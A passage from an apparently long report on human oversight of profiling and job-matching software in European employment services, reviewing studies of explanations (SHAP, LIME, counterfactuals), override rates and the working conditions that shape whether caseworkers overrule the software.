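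Defenders of discretion can reply that rules against bad overrides also discourage good ones. At a workshop held by Scott and colleagues, participants said that the Polish system recorded every time a counsellor overruled the profile, and that some counsellors feared it was being used to monitor them. Danish caseworkers rejected a profiling tool partly because they had to justify each departure from it. A busy operator may accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong if overriding it requires a form and a supervisor's signature.

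A decision that lowers the chance of a quick placement is also not always a worse one. An operator who skips the top vacancy because the jobseeker dislikes shop work may be giving better advice. Several vacancies usually suit a jobseeker, and adding one to the list takes nothing away from them. The case for narrowing operators' discretion is therefore weaker for job matching than for profiling. It is stronger when the operator is choosing candidates for an employer, since moving one person onto a shortlist of five may push someone else off it.

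### Jobseekers who cannot see or contest the result

Improving the operator's judgement does not give the jobseeker any say. Scott and colleagues report that unemployed people in Poland and Austria had no right to question or appeal the profile the system assigned them. In Poland, anyone who refused profiling lost their unemployed status and the rights that came with it, including access to public healthcare.

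Scott and colleagues held a workshop in Berlin in October 2021 to find out what jobseekers wanted from such tools. The participants were 13 unemployed migrants, most of whom had refugee status. They discussed their experiences with the German employment service and reviewed a translation of the Work Profiler, a Dutch questionnaire that predicts a person's chance of finding work within a year. They wanted contact with a counsellor, useful guidance and recognition of their whole situation. One woman complained that she had been offered supermarket jobs despite her university degree.

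Most participants did not object to profiling if it helped them find direction, but they did not want the service to use it to pressure them or deny them support. One participant thought a low score would make them want to give up, while another expected to learn from it.

Scott and colleagues conclude that the output should be written mainly for the jobseeker, be understandable, and suggest something the person can do. They say it should not decide who receives support, and that jobseekers and counsellors both need a way to contest it. They also argue that small changes to the software are not enough while employment services concentrate on rationing limited resources. Their workshop was small, and all the participants spoke fairly good German and were already on a training course funded by the employment service. People who are newer to the country or have less support might want something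 different. The participants were discussing profiling rather than matching, but the complaint about supermarket jobs applies equally to matching.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. In *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight*, a May 2026 presentation, Tuite points out that these people are mostly staff and other professionals, and that the citizen affected by a decision has little part in how oversight works in practice. In Tuite's view, oversight then turns into override, where the operator gains the authority to overrule the machine but the jobseeker still depends on the operator to interpret and pass on the information. Tuite finds that Pieterson's study of AI in employment services also treats the caseworker as the main user and interpreter of the data.

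Tuite's alternative comes from HECAT, an EU-funded research project that tried to build a tool for jobseekers and caseworkers to use together. *Report and model for developing pathways for disruptive technologies into public services* (Griffin, Tuite and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's guiding principle as working with unemployed people instead of on them. The resulting website, MyLabourMarket, gives information on pay and job quality and estimates how long a person may remain unemployed. Jobseekers can use it alone or with a caseworker, so the operator is not the only person who sees the estimate. The project developed and piloted the website with Slovenia's employment service.

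According to Tuite, the Slovenian pilot involved 24 unemployed people, 14 caseworkers and counsellors, and six managers. The caseworkers liked the technology but believed they should control access to the information. The unemployed people wanted to see it themselves and to have a caseworker's help in using it. The pilot relied on interviews and demonstrations, and Tuite belongs to the team that developed the tool. The pilot is reasonable evidence of what people in one country wanted, but it cannot establish whether shared access leads to better jobs.

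Defenders of operator control can point out that jobseekers in both Berlin and Slovenia wanted a person to help them. They can also argue that jobseekers who see their scores can't necessarily change them. Italy's SIISL already shows jobseekers their scores, and Giubileo still wanted people to mediate. A jobseeker who objects to a recommendation needs someone with the authority to correct it, and the operator is usually the closest person who has it.

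Even so, the German forecasting study gives good support for involving jobseekers, whose predictions added more to the algorithm's than the caseworkers' did. In the invented case, Paolo himself said that he would like to work from home. If the screen had also shown him why the wholesaler's job was missing, he could have said that an invoice clerk doesn't lift furniture, and the operator could then have brought the job back. This would have given Paolo some control without leaving him to deal with the system alone.

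### The facts that divide the two sides

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much equal treatment matters compared with individual judgement and who should answer for a tool's mistakes. Much of the rest is about facts, and the evidence is thin. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) note that although regulators increasingly rely on a human in the loop, there is little empirical understanding of the real conditions that affect these decisions.

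The case for control through the interface depends heavily on whether explanations reveal errors. The Villafranca design has a sound basis if a breakdown of the score helps operators notice that a distance is misleading. But Green believes explanations often make recommendations more convincing, and if that is mainly what the breakdown does, adding more explanations could make the review worse.

An operator who notices a mistake must also be free to act on it, which depends on their time, their targets and what happens to staff who disagree with the system. If these conditions prevent overrides, a low override rate is weak evidence of how well operators judge recommendations, and narrowing their discretion would not fix the conditions.

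Researchers can test whether the overrides that do occur help jobseekers by comparing caseworkers' decisions with the Swedish profiling tool's recommendations. Frequent harmful overrides would strengthen the case for limits, while helpful ones would weaken both that case and Green's broader pessimism.

The operator's review may not cover the people and vacancies that the filters removed. If it doesn't, either the operator and the jobseeker need a way to see them, or the agency has to check the filters itself.

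## Whether explanations help operators judge a recommendation

An explanation helps an operator if it makes a bad recommendation easier to tell from a good one. Developers can explain a recommendation by showing how much each input raised or lowered the score, building a model simple enough for people to read, describing a change that would alter the result, or putting the reasons into sentences. Jobseekers and recruiters generally like having explanations. But among the experiments that also measured decisions, one on job matching found no improvement, and another on profiling found that explanations made caseworkers' decisions worse.

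### How SHAP divides a score among inputs

In a weighted sum like Villafranca's, each input's part of the score is its value multiplied by its weight. Dividing up the score is harder when the effect of one input depends on another. A distance of 20 km hardly matters to someone who drives but may rule out a job for someone who doesn't, and a complex model can learn such combinations. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a popular method for dividing up the scores of these models, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

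In an invented example, a jobseeker with no driving licence lives 20 km from a warehouse job. The software scores the match at 0.25, while the average score over all jobseekers and jobs is 0.50. SHAP compares the average scores the software would give if it had only some of the facts.

| Facts the software has | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| The job is 20 km away | 0.45 |
| The jobseeker has no licence | 0.46 |
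| Both | 0.25 |

Adding the distance first lowers the score by 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.45. Adding it after the licence lowers the score by 0.21, from 0.46 to 0.25. SHAP gives distance the average of these two effects and treats the missing licence in the same way:

distance = (−0.05 − 0.21) ÷ 2 = −0.13

no licence = (−0.04 − 0.20) ÷ 2 = −0.12

The two figures add up to the full gap of 0.25 between this match and the average. With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could be added.

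Operators can easily misread these figures. As Wan, Belo and Zejnilović point out in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), SHAP measures the difference from an average that may not correspond to any real case. In the example, an operator might wrongly conclude that getting a licence would add 0.12 to the score. The average of 0.45 for a job 20 km away already includes people without licences. If 80% of jobseekers have a licence, those who do would score 0.50 for this job, so getting one would add 0.25 to this jobseeker's current score of 0.25.

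Overlapping inputs also make the figures harder to interpret. If the developers added travel time, which largely duplicates distance, the two inputs would share the effect, and distance would look less important even though the job was the same. The figures describe the software rather than the labour market. If an explanation lists an age over 56 as raising someone's risk of long-term unemployment, a caseworker may mistake this for evidence that age is the cause.

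### Readable models, counterfactuals and written reasons

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) describes a Danish profiling tool with very few variables. If a jobseeker is not confident of finding work, the tool predicts an 83% risk of unemployment whatever the other answers are. For everyone else, it also uses age, previous employment and migration background. A caseworker could follow the whole model on a flowchart and see which answer led to the result.

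Readable models can be as accurate as more complex ones. The neural network in the Swedish employment service's profiling tool was right in 68% of cases. When the service tested alternatives, a simple linear model reached 66%, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models reached 74%. For job matching, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Job Recommendation Systems* (Tran, 2023) tested a readable method on data from the American job site CareerBuilder and found that it performed about as well as a more complex one. The test used records of past applications, so it did not measure whether people found the readable method easier to use.

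A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would produce a different result, such as "with a driving licence this job would rank third". In the SHAP example, it would reflect the full gain of 0.25. Mazzine and colleagues (2021) worked with over 12 million job listings and 3.5 million CVs from VDAB, the Flemish service. They found eight uses for counterfactuals in employment, including career advice and searching for bias in automated decisions.

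Counterfactuals may be most valuable to an operator for finding gaps in the file. If the screen showed that a forklift certificate would bring up twelve more vacancies, the operator would have a good reason to ask the woman from the warehouse whether she had one. Counterfactuals can therefore cover vacancies left off the list, which a breakdown of the listed jobs' scores cannot. A person still has to choose among the counterfactuals, because many different changes might bring a job onto the list. Berman notes that further education, for example, is feasible for some jobseekers and not for others.

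Developers can use a template or a language model to express any of this as written reasons. Sentences are easier to read than a table of numbers, but they can lose important differences. An operator will notice the gap between weights of 0.7 and 0.2 more easily than the gap between "moderately high" and "fairly low".

### What users prefer and how they decide

Researchers at Maastricht University have studied job-matching explanations with jobseekers, company representatives and recruiters. In interviews for *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), recruiters, whose work resembles an operator's, wanted to see the strongest arguments first so that they could defend a match to a client or supervisor. They also wanted to check the software's claims against the vacancy and to have the final say.

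*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) reports that jobseekers and recruiters preferred text to charts, while company representatives came to like graphs once they had learned to read them. Some recruiters wanted plenty of detail to use with clients, and others wanted a brief indication before applying their own expertise. These findings come from only six interviewees, who each spent about an hour helping to design the explanations.

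*Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) then tested whether explanations improved decisions. Ten jobseekers, ten recruiters and ten company representatives, some of whom came through the recruitment agency Randstad, each chose the best match from five recommendations for a jobseeker or company described to them. They did this twice with the same five recommendations, once with real explanations and once with random ones, in random order. The real explanations used text, a bar chart and a graph to show which connections between the person and the job had counted most in the model. The random explanations gave the same connections arbitrary weights.

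| Average result | Recruiters, random | Recruiters, real | All, random | All, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of choice (0–3) | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 299 | 282 | 366 | 330 |
| Transparency rating (1–10) | 6.70 | 7.20 | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness rating (1–10) | 5.85 | 6.45 | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust rating (1–10) | 5.35 | 5.55 | 6.36 | 6.65 |

Real explanations made no statistically significant difference to any of these measures in any of the three groups. The ratings were slightly higher with real explanations, but the choices were slightly less accurate. Participants gave random explanations 7.12 out of 10 for transparency, which meant how well the explanations helped them understand the software's recommendations, even though the random ones gave them false information about those recommendations. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an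 explanation is accurate.

Participants mostly relied on their own judgement. Recruiters and company representatives most often chose a candidate whose past work was similar to the advertised job, and they described this similarity as the main reason for the software's recommendation. They did so even when the random explanation gave work experience less weight than average. Many used the text to find facts about the candidate or job rather than to understand the ranking, and often missed the difference between phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important".

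The study could easily have missed a real benefit. With ten people in each group, only a large effect would have been statistically significant, and 23 of the 30 participants kept their first choice when they saw the same list again. The researchers also counted the match that had progressed furthest on Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site, as "correct", although another candidate might have been just as suitable.

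Schellingerhout and colleagues conclude that explanations should support people's own reasoning rather than persuade them, and should refer directly to the CV or vacancy. This seems sensible for job centres. An operator can check "The vacancy requires two years' experience and the CV shows three" in seconds, which makes it more useful than "experience was very important". However, the experiment did not compare these two kinds of wording.

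A language model can also answer questions about its explanation. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) tested a system in which several AI agents explain hiring decisions to jobseekers in conversation. Participants who found the feedback easier to act on also tended to trust it more (correlation 0.54). Most of those who trusted it said they did so because it showed how their profile matched the job's requirements. The researchers found no invented facts in the answers, but in long conversations the system sometimes lost details from the CV or the job description. Both measures in the correlation are participants' perceptions, and the Maastricht participants also gave random explanations reasonable trust ratings. The result is a good reason to include practical advice in an explanation, but it doesn't show that people can tell when the system is wrong.

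### When a reason contradicts what a caseworker believes

The Maastricht participants had little at stake, but caseworkers in a profiling experiment were dealing with real jobseekers, and the explanations did affect their decisions. The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres of a public employment service in the EU. Software rated each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high, and caseworkers could keep the rating or replace it with their own. The 77 caseworkers at three centres saw only the risk score and the rating, while the 79 at the other three also saw the six inputs that SHAP ranked as most influential.

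*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) compared the final risk ratings with what later happened to the jobseekers. It focused on a disagreement about college education. The software tended to associate a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while caseworkers tended to lower the risk ratings of people who had one.

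The analysis covered 5,728 cases that the software rated as high-risk. Showing an explanation lowered the accuracy of the final rating by about 3.5 percentage points when the explanation did not list college education, and by about 14 points when it did. Most of the additional loss came from cases where caseworkers changed the rating. Wan and colleagues suggest that the surprising reason drew caseworkers' attention away from other relevant facts. A caseworker who sees "college education" listed as a risk may decide that the software has made an obvious mistake and overlook the five other inputs on the screen.

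In their 2022 analysis of the same experiment, Wan and colleagues found that caseworkers became more confident when an explanation listed factors they already relied on. Explanations with at least four such factors raised confidence by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale compared with explanations that had none, after adjusting for the corresponding difference at centres where staff saw no explanations. The researchers consider the extra confidence unwarranted, because a familiar reason doesn't make a prediction more likely to be right. The finding gives some support to Green's concern that explanations make recommendations more convincing without making them easier to judge.

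The researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres rather than individual caseworkers, and with only six centres, other differences between them could account for part of the effect. The pandemic also began during the experiment and may have changed the link between education and unemployment. Wan and colleagues accept that disagreement could improve decisions in other settings, where caseworkers have useful information that the software lacks.

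Their proposed remedies seem more promising than hiding the explanation. A service could tell caseworkers why the software associates a college education with higher risk, and show them afterwards whether they or the software had been right. The caseworkers in the experiment received no such feedback. Feedback would be harder to provide for job matching, because the outcomes of rejected matches usually stay unknown.

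### Reasons in Sweden's decision letters

Jobseekers may need an explanation too, especially if they want to appeal. Berman examined the letters that the Swedish employment service sends jobseekers about Prepare and Match, a support programme for which software recommends participants. A template generates the reasons in the letters automatically, and the service instructs caseworkers not to edit them. Each letter names four factors that supposedly contributed most to the assessment, for example the length of unemployment, unemployment history, city of residence and working time.

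The letter doesn't state what the service recorded for these factors or whether each one helped or hurt the person's case. A jobseeker cannot tell from "city of residence" whether moving would change the decision, or even whether the service has the right city on file. Caseworkers see a similar list of ten factors, and one caseworker told evaluators that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale".

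The list can also be wrong. The template always puts the length of unemployment first, even for people who have been out of work so long that their estimated job prospects probably matter more. It takes the other factors from LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by approximating the complex model with a simpler one for similar cases. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, and here it explains only the estimate of the person's job prospects. The final recommendation also depends on the length of unemployment and on thresholds, which the service adjusts partly to fit its budget and which the letter doesn't mention.

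Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding work. The software places this person "too near" to the job market for the programme. If age had lowered the estimate, the letter could still list age as a reason for this result, even though age had made the person seem further from the job market.

Written reasons can be much clearer, as in a letter from Sweden's social insurance agency that explains a cut in sickness benefit by stating the rule, the recipient's recorded working hours and the agency's conclusion. The recipient can dispute the hours or the conclusion. For the employment service, Berman suggests a readable model and a letter that lists points, such as +5 for long unemployment, +2 for seeking part-time work and −3 for good local job prospects, where a higher total means a greater need for support. Jobseekers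 could also ask the system questions such as "What if I move to Stockholm?" These proposals are reasonable, but Berman based them on an analysis of the texts and the tool's design, and did not test whether jobseekers understood the existing letters or would understand the new ones better.

A German project has involved caseworkers at an earlier stage. Researchers from the University of Augsburg and the research institute of the German employment agency are designing a job-matching prototype. Drawing on interviews with caseworkers, Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI* that a central difficulty is making placement more efficient while keeping citizens' trust. The design elements they draw from the project include attention to bias in the data, fairness and explanations, which they regard as a precondition for human oversight.

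This is a sound starting point, since an operator can hardly check a score without knowing what it is based on. The interviews can help developers decide what to explain and how to fit it into an appointment. Developers would still need to test how the finished explanations affect decisions, because the Maastricht participants were satisfied with random explanations.

### An accurate explanation of the wrong ranking

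More accurate letters would help Swedish jobseekers see how the service had reached a decision. But an accurate explanation doesn't establish that the software is pursuing the right objective. A job-matching model can learn to predict clicks, applications or hires, and each of these can produce a different ranking. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that none of them fully reflects what a vacancy is worth to a jobseeker. Their measure is:

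value = p × σ × log(1 + exp(Δ/σ))

Here p is the probability that an application leads to a job. The surplus, Δ, is how much the person would benefit from the job minus the minimum benefit that would make applying worthwhile. This minimum is higher when p is low, because applying takes effort and rejection is unpleasant. σ reflects how much people's tastes vary in ways the software cannot observe. The probability that someone applies is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), so it rises with the surplus.

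The following two vacancies are invented, with σ set to 1.

| Vacancy | Chance of being hired after applying (p) | Surplus (Δ) | Chance of applying | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.11 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.29 |

Software that predicts which jobs people will apply for would rank A first. A SHAP explanation might list good pay, the right occupation and a short commute, all with correct figures, and the operator could check each reason against the advert and find no mistake. But B is worth nearly three times as much to the jobseeker, because 19 out of 20 applications for A fail. The explanation shows why people apply for A, but the operator also needs to know how rarely they get the job.

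A readable model can have the same problem. France Travail, the French service, matches people to vacancies with a score based mainly on a weighted average. Occupation and skills each count for about a third, the distance a person is willing to travel for a tenth, and pay for less than 7%. An operator could follow a calculation like this from start to finish, but the score mainly measures how well a vacancy fits the person's search criteria, not their chance of being hired.

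Bied and colleagues tested a simplified version of this score against other rankings in two randomized experiments with France Travail. They emailed jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 people took part in March 2022 and 30,973 in June 2023. Each participant saw ten vacancies chosen by one of several ranking methods, with no operator involved. The rankings differed widely. On average, the vacancy ranked first by predicted hires ranked only 2,027th by search criteria.

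In 2022, participants clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies chosen by search criteria. A ranking that combined search criteria with predicted hires drew about 15% more clicks, and jobseekers rated it highest. For the 2023 experiment, the researchers added two rankings, one based on predicted applications and the other on hires predicted from preferences and likely applications. Each drew roughly twice as many applications as the search-criteria ranking, though participants still applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw.

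Bied and colleagues then used the results to estimate the value of each ranking to jobseekers. The two new rankings did much better than ranking by search criteria. The one that predicted hires came close to the best possible ranking under their formula and was slightly ahead of the one that predicted applications, a difference they describe as modest. Jobseekers therefore lost much less from a ranking that predicted applications than the example of vacancies A and B might suggest.

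They warn, however, that ranking by applications could do much worse where recommendations have a stronger effect on what people apply for. This may be the case in job-centre appointments. A jobseeker who ignores an emailed vacancy might apply for it if an operator recommends it, particularly if refusing could affect her benefits.

The experiments provide good evidence about clicks and applications but much less about employment. The first led to only three recorded hires through the recommended vacancies, and in the second, hires were still too rare for a reliable comparison. Because every participant received recommendations, the experiments cannot show whether the recommendations helped people find work. The estimates of value also depend on the researchers' model of how people search for jobs. The scores behind the two new rankings were the main predictors in those estimates, which may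 have favoured these rankings. The formula also ignores competition, although a vacancy becomes less valuable if the software recommends it to hundreds of people.

An operator choosing between A and B would be better informed with separate figures for how well the job suits the person and the chance of being hired. Some participants in the 2022 experiment saw star ratings of this kind beside their first two vacancies. Taking the stars into account did not change how the rankings compared, but this doesn't show whether the stars helped people choose. A job centre could test this by giving operators pairs of vacancies like A and B, with and without the separate figures, and counting how often they recommend the better one.

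## Whether working conditions allow operators to override

An operator who can see that vacancy B is better than vacancy A still has to be free to recommend it. Overriding the software may require time she doesn't have, a written reason or a manager's signature, and she may worry about how disagreeing with it will look. Researchers have studied these pressures closely in Poland, where job centres used a profiling tool until 2019 and staff almost never changed its results. In a Swiss pilot of a targeting tool, caseworkers could ignore the advice without giving a reason, and they mostly did. Neither tool ranked vacancies, but both gave ordinary job-centre staff a computed result and left them the final decision.

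### How often Polish counsellors changed a profile

The Polish tool sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance" using 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as age, education and length of unemployment, from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer carried a score, and the scores determined the profile. About a third of unemployed people fell into the third profile, which excluded them from all the regular support programmes. Most of them received no offer of support, because job centres rarely ran the special programmes meant for this group.

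Counsellors could replace the profile with another. According to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but changes made up only 0.58% of all profilings. At that rate, a counsellor who profiled the average 2014 caseload of 234 people would change one or two profiles.

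The known reasons for changing a profile vary, and it is unclear how common each was. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match the answers. Some counsellors made changes because of homelessness, which came up repeatedly in interviews but was missing from the tool's list of 22 obstacles to work. One strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Other staff adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker expected, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society.

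### What it cost a counsellor to disagree

Counsellors had little time to form their own view. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less. Many took place in open-plan or shared offices, where a jobseeker might not want to mention an illness or a criminal record.

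Counsellors could accept the profile without any further step, but had to type a justification to change it. If that took two minutes, it would lengthen a four-minute interview by half. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite this requirement as one reason counsellors rarely changed profiles. Job-matching software can create the same imbalance if counsellors can recommend the first vacancy with one click but must fill in a form to recommend the ninth.

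Requiring a superior's approval takes up a second person's time. Sweden's employment service has approval rules for its profiling tool, and Danish managers must approve the cost when a caseworker requests medical documentation, as Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) explain in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*. A manager may catch a careless decision this way, but the operator has to persuade someone who probably hasn't met the jobseeker and may also be assessing the operator's work.

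Performance targets can discourage operators from correcting a recommendation even when the correction is easy to make. The Polish reform gave more money to job centres with better results, and managers could pass it on to staff as bonuses. Staff then tended to give programme places to the people most likely to find work. A counsellor probably had little to gain from moving someone out of the third profile, since that person would be harder to place than others competing for support. In job matching, a target for quick placements would reward an operator for sending the woman with the forklift certificate to the nearby shop, even if the operator thought the warehouse job suited her better.

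Fear of blame also discourages operators from overriding the software. The Polish software recorded every change to a profile and displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it was doing so. The ministry could check the justifications. Counsellors who changed a profile therefore put their own reasoning on record, while those who accepted a wrong one had followed the procedure. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, wants operators to be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions", according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidance. A decision log makes this harder because, although it helps a service find faults in its software, it also shows managers which operators disagree with the software most.

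Training affects what operators think an override is for. The Polish training materials presented jobseekers as likely to give false answers to get services, and the ministry advised counsellors not to show jobseekers the questionnaire. Counsellors trained this way learned to look for faults in jobseekers' answers, which prepared them poorly to find faults in the software.

These pressures differ from automation bias. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that Polish staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the influence of policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. The Polish evidence supports this argument well, because better explanations would not have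 helped a counsellor who already doubted the result. It does not show how much each pressure mattered. To measure that, a service would have to change one condition at a time, for instance by dropping the written justification in some offices.

### Disagreement that leaves no record

The 0.58% figure covers only cases where counsellors openly changed a profile. They could also influence the result through the answers they entered. One counsellor said that for a homeless person she ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and poor "self-presentation" if it was hygiene. When someone was willing to commute three hours a day only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether to record them as willing. Some probably skipped questions whose answers they thought they knew. Jobseekers could not correct any of this because they did not see which answers the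 counsellor had ticked.

A counsellor who wanted a different profile could therefore choose different answers, and the system would record that she had accepted its recommendation. Job-matching software has the same weakness, because an operator can change the maximum distance or the preferred hours until the vacancy she favours reaches the top. Changing the inputs is sometimes a proper correction, as when she adds a missing certificate. At other times it puts false information in the file, which will affect the jobseeker's later searches.

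### Two explanations for a low override rate

If operators rarely override a tool, its recommendations may be good, or the operators may not be free to disagree. The first explanation is hard to accept for Poland. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a model from psychological testing and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

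For a better-designed tool, the override rate alone cannot show whether working conditions allow operators to override. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators in two offices each review 1,000 recommendations and override six, so both offices report a rate of 0.6%. In the first office, operators privately disagree with eight recommendations, so they override 75% of the ones they disagree with. In the second, they disagree with 120 and override only 5% of them.

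A service could distinguish between the two explanations by collecting other data.

| What the service could check | Result if the recommendations are good | Result if operators are not free to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' confidential opinions on a sample of cases | They mostly agree with the software | They often disagree but do not override |
| A second review of random cases, with ample time | Reviewers find few errors | Reviewers find many errors that operators let through |
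| Override rates after some offices, chosen at random, drop the written reason | Little change | A clear rise |
| Override rates on busy and quiet days | Similar | Lower on busy days |
| Changes to answers or settings just before the operator accepts a result | Rare, and mostly factual corrections | Frequent, often without new information |

The service should ask for the confidential opinions both before and after operators see the recommendation, to distinguish operators who sincerely changed their minds from those whose working conditions kept them from expressing disagreement. Operators who changed their minds may have learned something or may have trusted the software too much. The second review helps identify operators who do not notice errors. If they agree with recommendations that careful reviewers find to be wrong, giving them more freedom to override will not solve the problem.

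### The Swiss caseworkers who ignored the advice

Swiss caseworkers worked under nearly the opposite conditions. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a randomized pilot that ran in 21 employment offices from mid-2005 to the end of the year. The software predicted how many months of stable employment each jobseeker would have over the next year if they started each type of support programme, or if they started none for the time being. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job-search or personality course. The screen marked the best options in green and the worst in red.

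The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and withheld them from 137 others in the same offices. Caseworkers with access had a one-hour introduction and remained completely free to make their own choices. The researchers also calculated predictions for the control group's jobseekers, without showing anyone the results, so they could compare how often each group of caseworkers made choices that matched the software's advice.

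| Result, excluding Geneva | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matched the top recommendation | 12% | 12% |
| Choice matched any of the options marked as best | 29% | 29% |

One reason is that caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of the jobseekers concerned, and 21 of the caseworkers never opened any. In Geneva, which the researchers left out of most of the analysis, caseworkers almost completely ignored the tool. Behncke and colleagues also estimated the effect of opening a prediction and found no general increase in choices that followed the advice.

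They also briefly report no clear effect on employment, but give no figures. Since caseworkers did not follow the recommendations, the pilot could not show whether following them would have helped jobseekers.

The caseworkers' choices differed clearly from the software's recommendations. Behncke and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers were overconfident in their own experience, or saw the tool as a threat to their autonomy if the government later made it binding. A similar Canadian system never came into use, partly because caseworkers feared for their jobs.

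Some caseworkers may have disregarded the predictions because they reasonably disagreed about aims. In a separate survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation. Another 35% named lasting reintegration and 25% a rapid return to work, the aim that Swiss law emphasises. The software predicted months in stable employment over one year, which was not what many of them were trying to achieve. Caseworkers also had little chance to learn whether the software predicted better than they did, because they often lost track of people who left the employment office.

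Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the recommendations during a pilot. This would help test whether the recommendations work, but it would weaken the caseworkers' role as a check, since they would lose money by rejecting a bad one. The researchers accept that such payments might often not suit a nationwide system, and that tight restrictions could damage caseworkers' motivation and waste what they know about their clients.

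### Deference, disregard and the default

The Swiss "override rate", which counts any departure from the top recommendation as an override, was 88%. Caseworkers who had never seen the recommendations departed from them just as often, so the rate is not evidence that caseworkers reviewed them. Human control can fail when operators ignore recommendations as well as when they defer to them. An operator who never opens a recommendation can still decide for herself, but she cannot use the software to notice an option she has missed.

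A plausible explanation for both results is that staff usually did what took the least effort. In Poland the software's profile stood unless a counsellor typed a reason for changing it, while Swiss caseworkers made their own choice and had to log in to a separate website to use the prediction. The two countries also differed in workload, in what was at stake and in how staff saw the tools, so the comparison is only suggestive. It suggests that operators are likely to accept a vacancy the software has selected in advance if they must justify any change, and to ignore a ranked list if it is on a separate system they don't have to open.

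### What Danish caseworkers wanted from a tool

Staff may be more willing to use a recommendation that helps them with something they already find difficult. In 2019, Flügge and colleagues held a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The participants discussed a fictional 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression, and voted on whether software should make or advise on four decisions in the case. The researchers then interviewed job-centre staff and observed meetings with jobseekers for nine hours.

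| Decision | Software may decide | Software may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical documentation | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Start with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move to a less demanding internship for health reasons | 1 | 13 | 7 |

For each decision, most participants wanted advice rather than automation, although nine of the 23 who voted on medical documentation would let software decide whether to request it. Participants also valued advice that could help caseworkers persuade others. A recommendation to request medical documentation could help convince a manager to pay for it, and evidence that an internship had helped most people in a similar situation could help convince the jobseeker. One participant wanted a reminder if someone had failed to complete nine internships, but said the advice "should not be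 archived" because the caseworker was still the specialist.

Caseworkers imagined these uses, and Flügge and colleagues did not observe anyone using a tool to win an argument with a manager. They found that caseworkers struggled to understand Denmark's actual prediction of long-term unemployment and were unsure of its value. Backing of this kind could also work against an operator, because a manager who accepts the software's advice as a reason to spend money may treat the opposite advice as a reason to refuse.

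After the interviews, some of the votes looked too simple. Requesting medical documentation had seemed routine in the workshop, but caseworkers explained that a jobseeker might take the request as a sign of distrust, so the timing mattered. One caseworker described a woman who used cannabis and needed treatment. Cannabis use alone did not exempt her from job-search requirements, but the caseworker registered her as on sick leave so that she could start treatment without risking a sanction. The decision may well have been right for her, but it would be awkward to justify on a form that managers inspect.

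Some participants worried that busy staff would follow the software without thinking, and one compared this to losing the ability to navigate without GPS. Another feared that caseworkers would rely less on their colleagues for advice. That would remove a useful check, since a caseworker who doubts a recommendation can ask a colleague without making a formal objection.

### Newer evidence on staff and AI tools

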